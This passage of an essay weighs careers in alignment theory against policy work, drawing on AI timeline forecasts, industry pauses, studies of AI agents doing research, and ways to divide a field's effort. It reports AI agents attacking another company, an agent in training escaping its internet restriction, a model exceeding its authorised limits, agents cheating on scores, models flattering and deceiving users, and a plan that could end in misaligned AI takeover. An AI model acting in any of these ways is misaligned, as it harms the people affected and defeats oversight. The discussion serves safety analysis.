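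Grace also asks who "we" are when people say that we can't slow down because China won't. If American leaders would accept a slowdown but fear China, then China is very well placed to propose one. Someone in Washington with no good options might know someone in Beijing who has some. Grace wrote to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia for a survey, and perhaps a hundred replied, in much the same way as Americans would have.

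### What changed in 2026

Grace guessed in 2022, with little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown. In 2026 some of those leaders said they were convinced. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between those companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to host evaluators.

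In the letter known as "Pacing the Frontier", more than a thousand employees also called for a potential industry-wide slowdown. When MIRI explained why it was time for a global conversation, it mentioned these calls, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, and a series of incidents in which AI systems went rogue.

Neither the essay nor the letter directly delayed anything. An evaluator inside a company can report that a model is dangerous, but somebody still has to hold it back. Researchers surely contributed to both in a general way, since they had been making the same arguments for two decades. It is much harder to say that either would have been different if one particular alignment researcher had worked on mathematics instead.

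The companies' own pauses did delay their work somewhat. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week break in one kind of training for its latest models, after its agents attacked another company in July. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

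By the earlier arithmetic, delaying AGI by 12 days would justify ten years of one person's work. The two-week pause would meet that threshold only if that person caused it and AGI then arrived two weeks later, and neither is likely. OpenAI stopped because its systems had misbehaved, and it stopped only some of its work. The researchers with the best claim to have caused a delay are probably those whose tests kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. They were doing experimental work inside the company, so their success is not much of an argument for leaving theory to become a campaigner.

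Anthropic's six-week postponement in November looks more like the result of persuasion, since by Amodei's account no incident prompted it, and it came two months after his essay. Grace was right that company leaders can be persuaded, but so far persuasion has led to delays of only weeks.

Governments did less. On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. None of these measures requires anyone to slow down, though an auditor might one day find a reason for a company to do so.

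The same month, Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, agreed to begin talks on the most advanced AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks would start by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. The countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

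Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

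None of these agreements delays a training run. The measure most likely to slow anyone was a US action against China. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and that China objected. This may hold back Chinese developers, but it gives American ones no reason to wait.

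The dialogue could still matter later, because two governments that wanted to stop a dangerous project would need to hear about it quickly and agree on how to test it. The United States and China have made a small start on both. Researchers can help, as Scher did by advising the UN's scientists on verification, though there is little reason to credit him with anything Trump and Xi agreed to.

### How advocacy can fail

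Some people told Grace that a campaign to slow AI would turn AI researchers against the people who work on safety. Steven Byrnes, whom she quotes, expected regulation to fail and AI researchers to come to see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. Grace replied that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that many already think the risk is serious. The employees' letter supports her. She added that people outside the safety community can campaign if insiders fear a backlash.

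A campaigner can also ask for too much. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) insisted that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier development would prevent disaster, while acknowledging that politicians deal mostly in compromise. A politician who rejects a shutdown might have accepted a modest rule on testing, and demanding a shutdown could make that rule harder to pass by making the whole subject sound extreme. MIRI's fallback, the off switch, partly avoids this problem because politicians can support it before they are convinced they will ever need to use it.

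MIRI's dissenter worried instead that advocates outside the companies are in the wrong place. The events of 2026 fit this view fairly well. Every pause that year was a company's own decision, while the US government produced a voluntary accord. Grace is sceptical about working inside an AI company, though, because if the usual arguments about AI are correct, a superhuman system will pursue its own goals whatever the person who switches it on believes. She would still very much want to be in the room. An insider who can stop a release has a good deal of influence, but most people who join an AI company will never make that decision, and their ordinary work may bring dangerous AI closer.

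A pause can also help whoever ignores it. Belrose expects research to move to countries with looser rules. Anthropic risked helping its rivals when it postponed its next model on its own, although six weeks is probably too short for a distant rival to catch up. A longer pause would need its competitors to stop too, and they would want proof that everyone had. Trump told reporters in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead over other countries, according to The Straits Times. The best reply to these concerns is to make limits that others can check, and MIRI's governance team spends much of its time on that problem.

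A theorist might be bad at this work. MIRI's experience is mixed. Soares, who had spent years on technical research, co-wrote a bestseller and has done a large share of MIRI's work with policymakers, alongside Bourgon and the governance researchers. Being researchers may have helped them get a hearing. Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) introduced MIRI to the senators as a nonprofit that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. But MIRI also had to hire many new people, needed about a year to get them going, and by late 2025 was looking for staff with policy experience and writers who could make technical ideas accessible.

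The technical questions that MIRI's governance team wants to answer also suit some researchers better than others. The team asks, for example, whether governments could monitor the computing power that companies use for frontier AI, and how to verify what a chip has been doing without its owner being able to tamper with the evidence. Hardware engineers and cryptographers would be more useful here than a specialist in regret bounds. She might find more to do in the programme that MIRI's dissenter wanted, which would turn ideas about agents into standards that a regulator could apply, but somebody would have to develop the theory behind those standards first.

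## How much time is left and how much theory AI can do

A mathematician who begins a ten-year programme at the end of 2026 will finish at the end of 2036. That is early enough if Kosoy was right that several decades remain, but too late if AGI arrives when MIRI's researchers predicted in 2023 that it would. Forecasts made in 2026 differ even more, partly because they are about different events.

### Forecasts from both ends

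One of the fastest forecasts comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In May 2026 he put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target, rather than its forecast, for an automated AI researcher. Neither event would be a catastrophe in itself, but AI that can do AI research could bring forward other developments, including the systems that alignment theorists are trying to prepare for.

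The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) are at the slow end of the range of forecasts. The survey set a demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good forecasting record. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

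Forecasters on the website Metaculus fall in between. In late July they forecast August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which has to meet stricter criteria.

A five-year programme that starts now would end about ten months before the later Metaculus date, but three years after the point when Clark thinks AI will probably be building its own successors. A twenty-year programme would end in 2046, just before the medians in the slow survey. Whether a ten-year programme would finish in time depends almost entirely on whose forecast is right.

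### The chance of finishing in time

The next few calculations are illustrations, not anyone's estimates. Suppose first that theory has to be ready before an AI builds its own successor. Clark's figure leaves a 40 per cent chance that no AI will have done this by the end of 2028. If the yearly risk stays the same after that, a ten-year programme has to get through five two-year periods, each with a 40 per cent chance, so its chance of finishing in time is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent.

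In the slow survey, an 80 per cent chance of AGI by 2100 and a median of 2050 imply a chance of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent by the end of 2050. This leaves a 60 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive in the next 24 years. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the ten-year programme has a 0.6^(10/24), or about 81 per cent, chance of finishing before AGI. The table repeats the calculation for other programme lengths and for the later Metaculus date.

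| Forecast behind the illustration | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: 60% by the end of 2028 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Middle: 50% by October 2032 | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| Slow: 40% by the end of 2050 | 90% | 81% | 65% |

The assumption of constant risk is hardest to defend in the top row. If 2028 passes without an AI that builds its own successor, the reasoning behind the fast forecast was probably wrong, and the risk in 2029 should be lower. A mathematician who can't choose between the fast and slow forecasts might give each a probability of 50 per cent. Her ten-year programme then has a chance of 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 41 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the slow forecast. If no such AI has been built by the end of 2028, she should raise her confidence in the slow forecast from 50 to about 71 per cent.

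So a long theory programme is mostly a bet that the slow forecasters are right. The researcher also has to multiply the chances in the table by the chance that the programme would succeed given enough time. But the table's figures apply only if theory keeps taking as long as it does now. If AI cut ten years of work to two, the chance of finishing under the fast forecast would rise from 1 to 40 per cent.

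### One model at two kinds of research

In 2026 two groups tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research and got nearly opposite results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on the model fix ten familiar faults in small language models, such as deception and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, write a short paper about it and use it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public tests. The score was the geometric mean of its progress towards a perfect result on each test, so a method that got halfway on two tests but made no progress on a third would score zero. Methods that significantly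 damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues point out that this comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

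Human ideas didn't help the agents, which is more worrying for human researchers. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents weren't especially original (98 per cent of their methods for one fault were variations on the same approach), but they didn't need to be, because they could try something and see at once whether the score went up. Of their 1,601 methods, 2.4 per cent involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

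In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without a score to optimize. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent got six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, additional computing for experiments, and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

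The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to the human authors' ideas. But they tested these ideas on small, artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When an AI reviewer criticised a draft, they added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of the credit unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

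Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. But the model's ability can't easily explain the contrast with the Anthropic study, which used the same model. More likely, the results differed because the agents in one study could measure their progress, while those in the other had to judge it.

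### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics seems to be on the measurable side, because a computer can check a proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written largely by a model it hadn't released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. About one problem in eleven therefore led to a manuscript. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

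About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). Somebody has to read the rest to check them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean code will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described opinion this way at the end of November.

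Reading the manuscripts is slow. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't make sense of the paper that solved one of his favourite problems. AI reviewers help, but not reliably. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a checking tool that runs on frontier models, checked eleven OpenAI preprints and found a real mistake in each that the company's own review had missed, though the main conclusions survived. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a proof after OSVerify had found a major error. Three further AI reviews passed the repaired proof, but OSVerify then found a second error that broke it.

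A Lean proof removes most of these doubts, but it only proves the statement in the code, which may not be the statement people care about. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't match its Lean code. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in OpenAI's paper.

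In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Proving this is part of a famous prize problem. A critic argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. If the critic is right, the proof wouldn't solve that part of the problem even if it has no errors.

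### If AI takes over the proofs

This evidence could mean that AI will take over alignment theory early, because so much of theory consists of proofs. Regret bounds like those Kosoy proves are precise statements that Lean can check. By 2 October, AI systems had produced complete Lean proofs for 40 of 50 theorems from a leading journal, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). Human mathematicians had already proved those theorems on paper, but many of the 722 manuscripts deal with problems nobody had solved.

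Humans would then choose the definitions and questions. In alignment, a bad definition could be disastrous. Suppose a theorist defines a user's welfare as the satisfaction the user reports, and an AI proves that a system never lowers welfare so defined. Lean would accept the proof even if the system worked by manipulating what users report.

People are not especially good at this part either. The researchers who translated the 50 theorem statements into Lean checked one another's work, but AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In another 7 cases, the models found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. People may still have the final say on what a theorem is supposed to mean, but AI was better at noticing when the written statement didn't match that meaning.

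AI may also come to choose questions. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the problems in the October release, and suspect that the model posed them itself. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the 372 groups of results for new constructions and proof methods that other mathematicians might reuse, and catalogued a number of candidates. Xie calls the judgements of novelty provisional and didn't run any of the Lean code. If those judgements are right, a theorist who plans to leave the proofs to AI and develop the concepts herself may not have very long to do so.

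### If AI stays weak at conceptual work

The other reading starts from the papers that the NeurIPS authors rejected. AI does well when an external test can separate good answers from bad ones, and the hardest parts of alignment theory have no such test. Kosoy's proposal for an AI that infers its user's values is only semi-formal, and no program can score whether it captures what people mean by values. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

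*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could go wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Alignment includes many vague tasks whose results people struggle to judge, so automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. The work would look convincing, and a company would release a dangerous system believing it was safe. Failing to find a solution would be less dangerous, because everyone would know about the failure.

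This problem affects some theory much more than the rest. ARC's algorithms estimate a number, such as how often a network does something disastrous, and if the event isn't too rare, anyone can check the estimate by running the network many times. An automated researcher could improve such an algorithm in much the same way as the Anthropic agents improved their training methods, but it couldn't improve a definition of an aligned agent this way, because there is no measured result to check the definition against.

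Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ten-year programme spends four years finding the right definitions and six years on proofs. AI that makes the proofs ten times faster cuts the total to 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 years, most of it spent on definitions. In the earlier illustration, this raises the chance of finishing in time under the fast forecast from 1 to about 12 per cent. If AI also made finding the definitions ten times faster, the programme would take one year and the chance would be 63 per cent.

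Going by the same numbers, a human would be most useful working on definitions. Cutting a quarter off the time spent on them saves a year, while cutting a quarter off the proofs saves less than two months. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150. Comparative advantage depends on places being limited, as they were for Ana and Ben, but at $4 an hour almost any number of agents can work on proofs. People keep an advantage mainly in work where adding more agents doesn't help, because someone still has to decide whether the result is right.

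### Speeding up AI to help alignment

If conceptual work slows theory down, an obvious response is to make AI better at it. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that AI has to be broadly aligned, good at AI research and good at messy conceptual questions before people can hand safety research over to it. They think a handover is safer while models are less capable, so they want AI to gain the skills needed for a handover earlier relative to more dangerous ones. They accept that working on these skills may speed up AI in general somewhat.

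Critics objected in 2026 that better conceptual reasoning would also speed up AI development. The rejected papers support this objection, because the agents in that experiment were doing ordinary machine-learning research, and poor judgement about questions without clear answers held them back. A model without this weakness would be more useful to every AI company.

In an invented example, dangerous AI is six years away, theory needs eight more years and an international treaty needs five and a half. If AI gets better at reasoning, the theory takes only four years, but dangerous AI arrives a year earlier, in five. The theory is then finished in time, but the treaty comes half a year too late. Whether this is an improvement depends on how likely the theory and the treaty each were to work.

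The critics also doubt that weak reasoning is the main obstacle to a handover. People would also have to trust the AI, and current models still flatter users and sometimes deceive them. Companies already have a strong incentive to improve their models' reasoning, so someone who wants to help with a handover might do better to work on trustworthiness.

One possible reply is to improve only a narrow skill, such as philosophy, but the gains may spread to other skills. For example, asking a model to think step by step turned out to help in many subjects, and it later inspired new ways of training models to reason. Another reply is that a few safety researchers can't noticeably speed up an industry this large. That may be true, but then they probably can't make AI much better at alignment theory either.

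The objection is persuasive against trying to improve AI's reasoning in general, but much less so against making existing AI more useful for alignment. For example, a theorist who states an open problem in Lean lets current systems attempt a proof without improving their reasoning.

### Starting in theory now

A newcomer who expects AI to take over the proofs has a reason to enter theory even if she thinks time is short, because AI might turn one good definition into a finished theory within months. She should not rely on unusual skill at proving theorems, because AI may soon produce on request the kind of result in Kosoy's bandit paper, which takes a person months. She would do better to practise turning vague worries into exact statements and looking for cases where those statements fail.

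She still needs to do some proofs, because mathematicians often find that a definition is wrong when they try to prove something with it. This is awkward for anyone still training. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that experts expect the upheaval to affect graduate students most.

If AI stays weak at conceptual work, her theoretical work will be harder to replace, but it will be slow and she will need years to get good at it. Theory is then a reasonable choice under the slow forecast. Under the fast forecast, she will probably not finish, which strengthens the case for policy work or a slowdown that could give theorists more time. An experienced theorist who already has a promising definition is in a better position than a beginner under either forecast.

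She can also test AI on her own subject, using the method from the study that the NeurIPS authors took part in. She gives an agent a question whose answer she has found but not yet published, then grades what it produces. The test takes a week and a few thousand dollars, and she can repeat it with a new question when a stronger model comes out. If an agent reaches her answer or a better one, she would have good reason to change her plans.

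## Spreading a field's effort over several approaches

A mathematician who starts a ten-year theory programme is mostly betting on the slow forecasts. She can't spend the same years betting on the fast ones, but the field as a whole can do both. Portfolio reasoning means judging a choice by what it adds to the field's whole mix of work. The name comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. His *What Does (and Doesn't) AI Mean for Effective Altruism?* (2017) argued that people should put resources into strategies that suit several AI scenarios.

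A field that cares only about the expected result should often spread its effort over several approaches, because doing so can raise that result. Investors usually spread their money to reduce risk, and may accept a lower average return for a smaller chance of ruin, a trade that such a field has no reason to make.

### Two approaches and 100 researchers

Suppose 100 researchers can each work on experiments or theory, and either could solve alignment. If n people work on an approach, their chance of success is 0.6n/(n + 20) for experiments and 0.3n/(n + 20) for theory. These numbers are invented, including the advantage they give experiments. The 0.6 is a ceiling because there is a 40 per cent chance that experiments can't solve alignment, however many people work on them.

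If all 100 do experiments, their chance of success is 0.6 × 100/120 = 0.50. If 30 of them move to theory, the experimenters' chance falls to 0.6 × 70/90 = 0.47, and the theorists' chance is 0.3 × 30/50 = 0.18. The field fails only if both approaches fail, and if the two are independent, the chance of that is 0.53 × 0.82 = 0.44. The split therefore raises the field's chance of success to about 0.56, and no other split does noticeably better.

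Spreading effort helps because each approach has diminishing returns. The hundredth experimenter adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the field's chance of success, while the first theorist adds about 0.7 points, even though half the time the experimenters would have succeeded without her.

But the researchers may not want to move to theory. After the split, an experimenter has a 47 per cent chance of working on an approach that succeeds, compared with 18 per cent for a theorist. If all 100 choose the approach that is more likely to work, the field's chance of success goes back to 50 per cent.

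80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends that people list the best opportunities open to their whole community, work out how they would ideally divide everyone among them, and then ask what each person can do to bring the actual division closer to the ideal. For a community that agrees on its priorities, 80,000 Hours suggests putting roughly 40 per cent of people into the most effective problem area and 23 per cent into the next one or two. Another 15 per cent would work on a range of neglected areas that might turn out to be important, 12 per cent would research priorities, and 10 per cent would work where success is likely. Any of these figures could easily be off by 10 points.

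These shares show how widely 80,000 Hours thinks a community should spread out, since even its favourite area gets less than half of the people. But they are for whole problems, such as AI or pandemics, so they don't settle how many people should do alignment theory.

### What people learn by trying

A field also has more reason than an individual to test an approach that will probably fail, because everyone can use the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher produces 1 unit a year with a known method. A new method has a 1 in 10 chance of producing 3 units a year and otherwise produces nothing, and she can find out which by trying it for two years. During the trial she produces 0.6 units on average instead of 2, a loss of 1.4. If she has eight years left afterwards and nobody else is interested, the knowledge is worth 0.1 × 2 × 8 = 1.6 units, so the trial is barely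 worthwhile. If 100 people would switch to the new method when it works, the knowledge is worth 160 units.

As a very rough guide, 80,000 Hours suggests that a community should devote 5 to 30 per cent of its resources to gaining information, through research or by testing new approaches. Its earlier *The value of coordination* argued that someone might take a job partly to find out what it is like and tell others. But the information is worth much less if other people ignore it.

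Theoretical research is a slow way to learn whether an approach works. Two years without a theorem may mean that the approach is hopeless or that the problem takes five years to solve. Even so, Soares's public admission in 2020 that MIRI's research push had largely failed was useful, because it gave other researchers a reason not to repeat it.

### Why each person should specialise

A field can spread its effort over several approaches even if each researcher specialises in one. Suppose each kind of work takes three years to learn and a researcher has ten years. She gets seven productive years if she specialises, but only four if she learns both theory and policy. A hundred specialists, split between the two, would therefore do 700 years of productive work and a hundred generalists only 400, although the field would be equally varied in both cases.

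Todd (2017) also argues, in *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, that larger groups can specialise more. In a group of two or three, everybody has to be a generalist, but 10,000 people can each become an expert and together achieve more than 10,000 times as much as one person could alone. 80,000 Hours used to encourage people to keep their options open, but now thinks this advice led too many into general careers such as consulting. It recommends specialising somewhat more, perhaps by spending several extra years on training. Comparative advantage helps to decide who should specialise in what.

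Someone who believes the forecasts of fast AI progress should be less willing to spend those extra years, for the same reason she should hesitate to switch fields.

### Kitcher's chemists

Philosophers of science have studied the same conflict between what is best for a group and what seems sensible to each member. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to discover the structure of an important molecule. They can either use X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

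In one version of Kitcher's model, n people using a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the ceiling on the method's chance of success and k measures how much each extra person helps. If N people can choose between a method with ceiling p₁ and a worse one with ceiling p₂, they should use both whenever ln(p₁/p₂) < kN. With ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, they should split up once there are enough people that putting everyone on the better method would give it a chance of success of more than 0.3, half its ceiling.

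Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass. Suppose a method needs 100 people to reach its maximum chance of success. By his formula, 10 people achieve less than 3 per cent of that maximum, and 50 people achieve half. A community of 100 should then put everyone on the better method, which gives a 0.6 chance of success. An even split would give only 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45. So a small field can spread itself too thinly, especially if each approach needs a large team.

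Kitcher argues, surprisingly, that selfish chemists may do better than high-minded ones. He imagines that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If too many chemists use X-rays, each has only a small chance of winning, so some switch to model-building. Similarly, if each successful approach earns a prize for one of the people who worked on it, our 100 researchers will stop switching at about 73 experimenters and 27 theorists. The field then has about a 0.56 chance of success, which is very close to the best possible.

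This fails when a method needs a critical mass, because one person who switches to it alone achieves nothing and wins nothing. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who switches and takes all her students with her. In alignment, a funder could do the same by paying several theorists at once, which might achieve far more than funding one and waiting to see how she does.

Kitcher thinks someone can work on an approach without believing in it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force was strong enough to move continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift, which later turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did, even if the evidence at the time was against them. Similarly, a mathematician who thinks experiments are more likely to succeed can choose to work on theory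 because too few people are doing it.

A scientist has to know what everyone else is doing to make that choice well. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, criticised Kitcher's model and a similar one by Michael Strevens for assuming that scientists know this. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people. Each scientist joined the project where she thought she would add most to the chance of success, but could see only colleagues within a certain distance, which represented how widely scientists communicate.

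When the scientists could see everyone, which took a range of about 24 units, they divided themselves well between the two projects. With a range of 12 units or less, most chose the easier project, and below 7 units nobody chose the harder one. A scientist who sees few colleagues acts as if the community were small, and in this model everyone in a small community chooses the easier project. Muldoon and Weisberg also found that scientists divided themselves badly if they didn't all know each project's chance of success.

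This result is a concern for altruists too. The simulated scientists each chose the approach where they thought they would add the most, roughly as 80,000 Hours advises, and they still all chose the same one. An alignment researcher who knows only the people in her own office could easily make the same mistake.

### How a field differs from an investment fund

Nobody can survey all of alignment research and quickly move effort between approaches, the way a fund manager can with a fund's holdings. Some funders come closer than others. According to 80,000 Hours, the foundation Coefficient Giving provides most of the money that people give in the name of effective altruism. It can decide to support more theorists, but it can't tell Anthropic or a government what to work on.

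People are also less interchangeable than money. If the 30 researchers who moved to theory were trained as experimenters, they might be only half as productive there and do the work of 15 theorists. Splitting would still raise the field's chance, but by only 3.5 percentage points, to about 0.535, instead of by 6 points, to 0.56.

A bad investment doesn't usually damage the rest of a portfolio, but a bad campaign can turn politicians against everyone who works on AI safety. The danger grows with the number of people who can act on their own. Suppose that ten groups consider the same harmful publicity stunt, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is a good idea. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

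Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Thomas Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse. In their example, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one mentions it at a conference. 80,000 Hours advises people considering a risky action to follow the median view of those who could take it.

This advice still leaves room for people like du Toit, who ignored what most of his colleagues thought, because he was risking mainly his own time. A theorist who pursues an unpopular idea and fails usually doesn't harm anyone else's work, though a theorem about learning could in principle help people build more capable AI. An unpopular campaign needs much more agreement before it starts.

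Approaches can also succeed or fail together. The table shows what happens to the 100 researchers if theory and experiments aren't independent.

| When theory succeeds | Chance if all do experiments | Chance with a 70–30 split |
|---|---|---|
| Only when experiments fail | 50% | 65% |
| Independently of experiments | 50% | 56% |
| Only when experiments succeed too | 50% | 47% |

Kitcher assumes that his two methods never both succeed, which makes splitting researchers between them look as good as possible. He makes this assumption to simplify the algebra, and writes that he would reach similar conclusions without it. That is true if the methods succeed or fail independently. But if theory works only when experiments would have worked anyway, the 30 theorists contribute nothing and the field has 30 fewer experimenters.

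Two approaches that look very different may still depend on the same conditions. A plan that needs four independent conditions, each with a 70 per cent chance of being met, has a 24 per cent chance of success (0.7⁴). Adding a second plan with four equally likely and independent conditions of its own raises the chance that at least one plan works to 42 per cent, but if the two plans share three conditions, it rises only to 31 per cent. Theory and experiments share at least one condition, because neither makes anyone safer unless AI companies use the results.

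*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends keeping several independent ways to succeed, so that one wrong assumption doesn't cause complete failure. It also favours plans that depend on few conditions. MIRI's governance team prefers an off switch followed by a halt, which the essay interprets as choosing the strategy with the fewest conditions.

### What would pay if time is short

Theory and a slowdown don't hedge each other, because theory is mostly useful when there is plenty of time, and a slowdown provides that time. If AI arrives quickly because nobody managed to slow it down, long theory programmes will be unfinished too.

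Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the timeline is long enough for theory, and that theory then has a 40 per cent chance of success. If the timeline is short, theory has no chance. Theory alone therefore has a 20 per cent chance of success overall. A campaign with a 20 per cent chance of turning a short timeline into a long one adds 4 percentage points (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4), for a total of 24 per cent. That leaves a 40 per cent chance that the campaign fails and the theory comes too late. If other researchers had a method with a 15 per cent chance of working in those cases, they would add 6 points, compared with the campaign's 4.

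A field that already has theorists and people working on a slowdown should want some work that could help within a year or two. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thought it plausible that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027. He complained in *What's the short timeline plan?* that few people had published detailed plans for this.

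One option is AI control, which means limiting what an AI can do so that it can't cause a catastrophe even if it tries to. Another is training current models to do trustworthy safety research. Both mostly involve experiments. A policy worker could try to get governments ready to stop a dangerous project at short notice, which would be more useful if time is short than a treaty that takes six years to negotiate. A theorist could help if AI soon does most of the proofs, but she would need to have the right definitions ready.

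### Planning for different amounts of political will

How much time researchers get depends partly on what governments and companies are willing to do. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt described four plans for different levels of political will. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement that allows a long slowdown. In Plan B, the US government helps to secure a shorter delay. In Plan C, the leading company is willing to use its lead over its rivals for safety work. In Plan D, the leading company won't slow down much, and a small number of employees do what they can.

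Different work is useful in each case. AI 2040, the plan that Decker criticised, is also called Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, says in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise that it would replace the race to superintelligence with about a decade of slower development. A ten-year theory programme could fit into that decade, but Plan C may allow only a few months.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises what a company should do in Plan C if it is 1 to 12 months ahead. It would keep improving its AI until the AI was just capable enough to take over safety research. Then it would pause, use most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy and good at that research, and hand the work over to it. With an unusually large lead, it could pause earlier. If China's progress came mostly from stolen American models, the company could slow down without losing much,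 because the Chinese developers would slow down too. According to the roadmap, Plan C would arguably still most likely end with a misaligned AI taking over.
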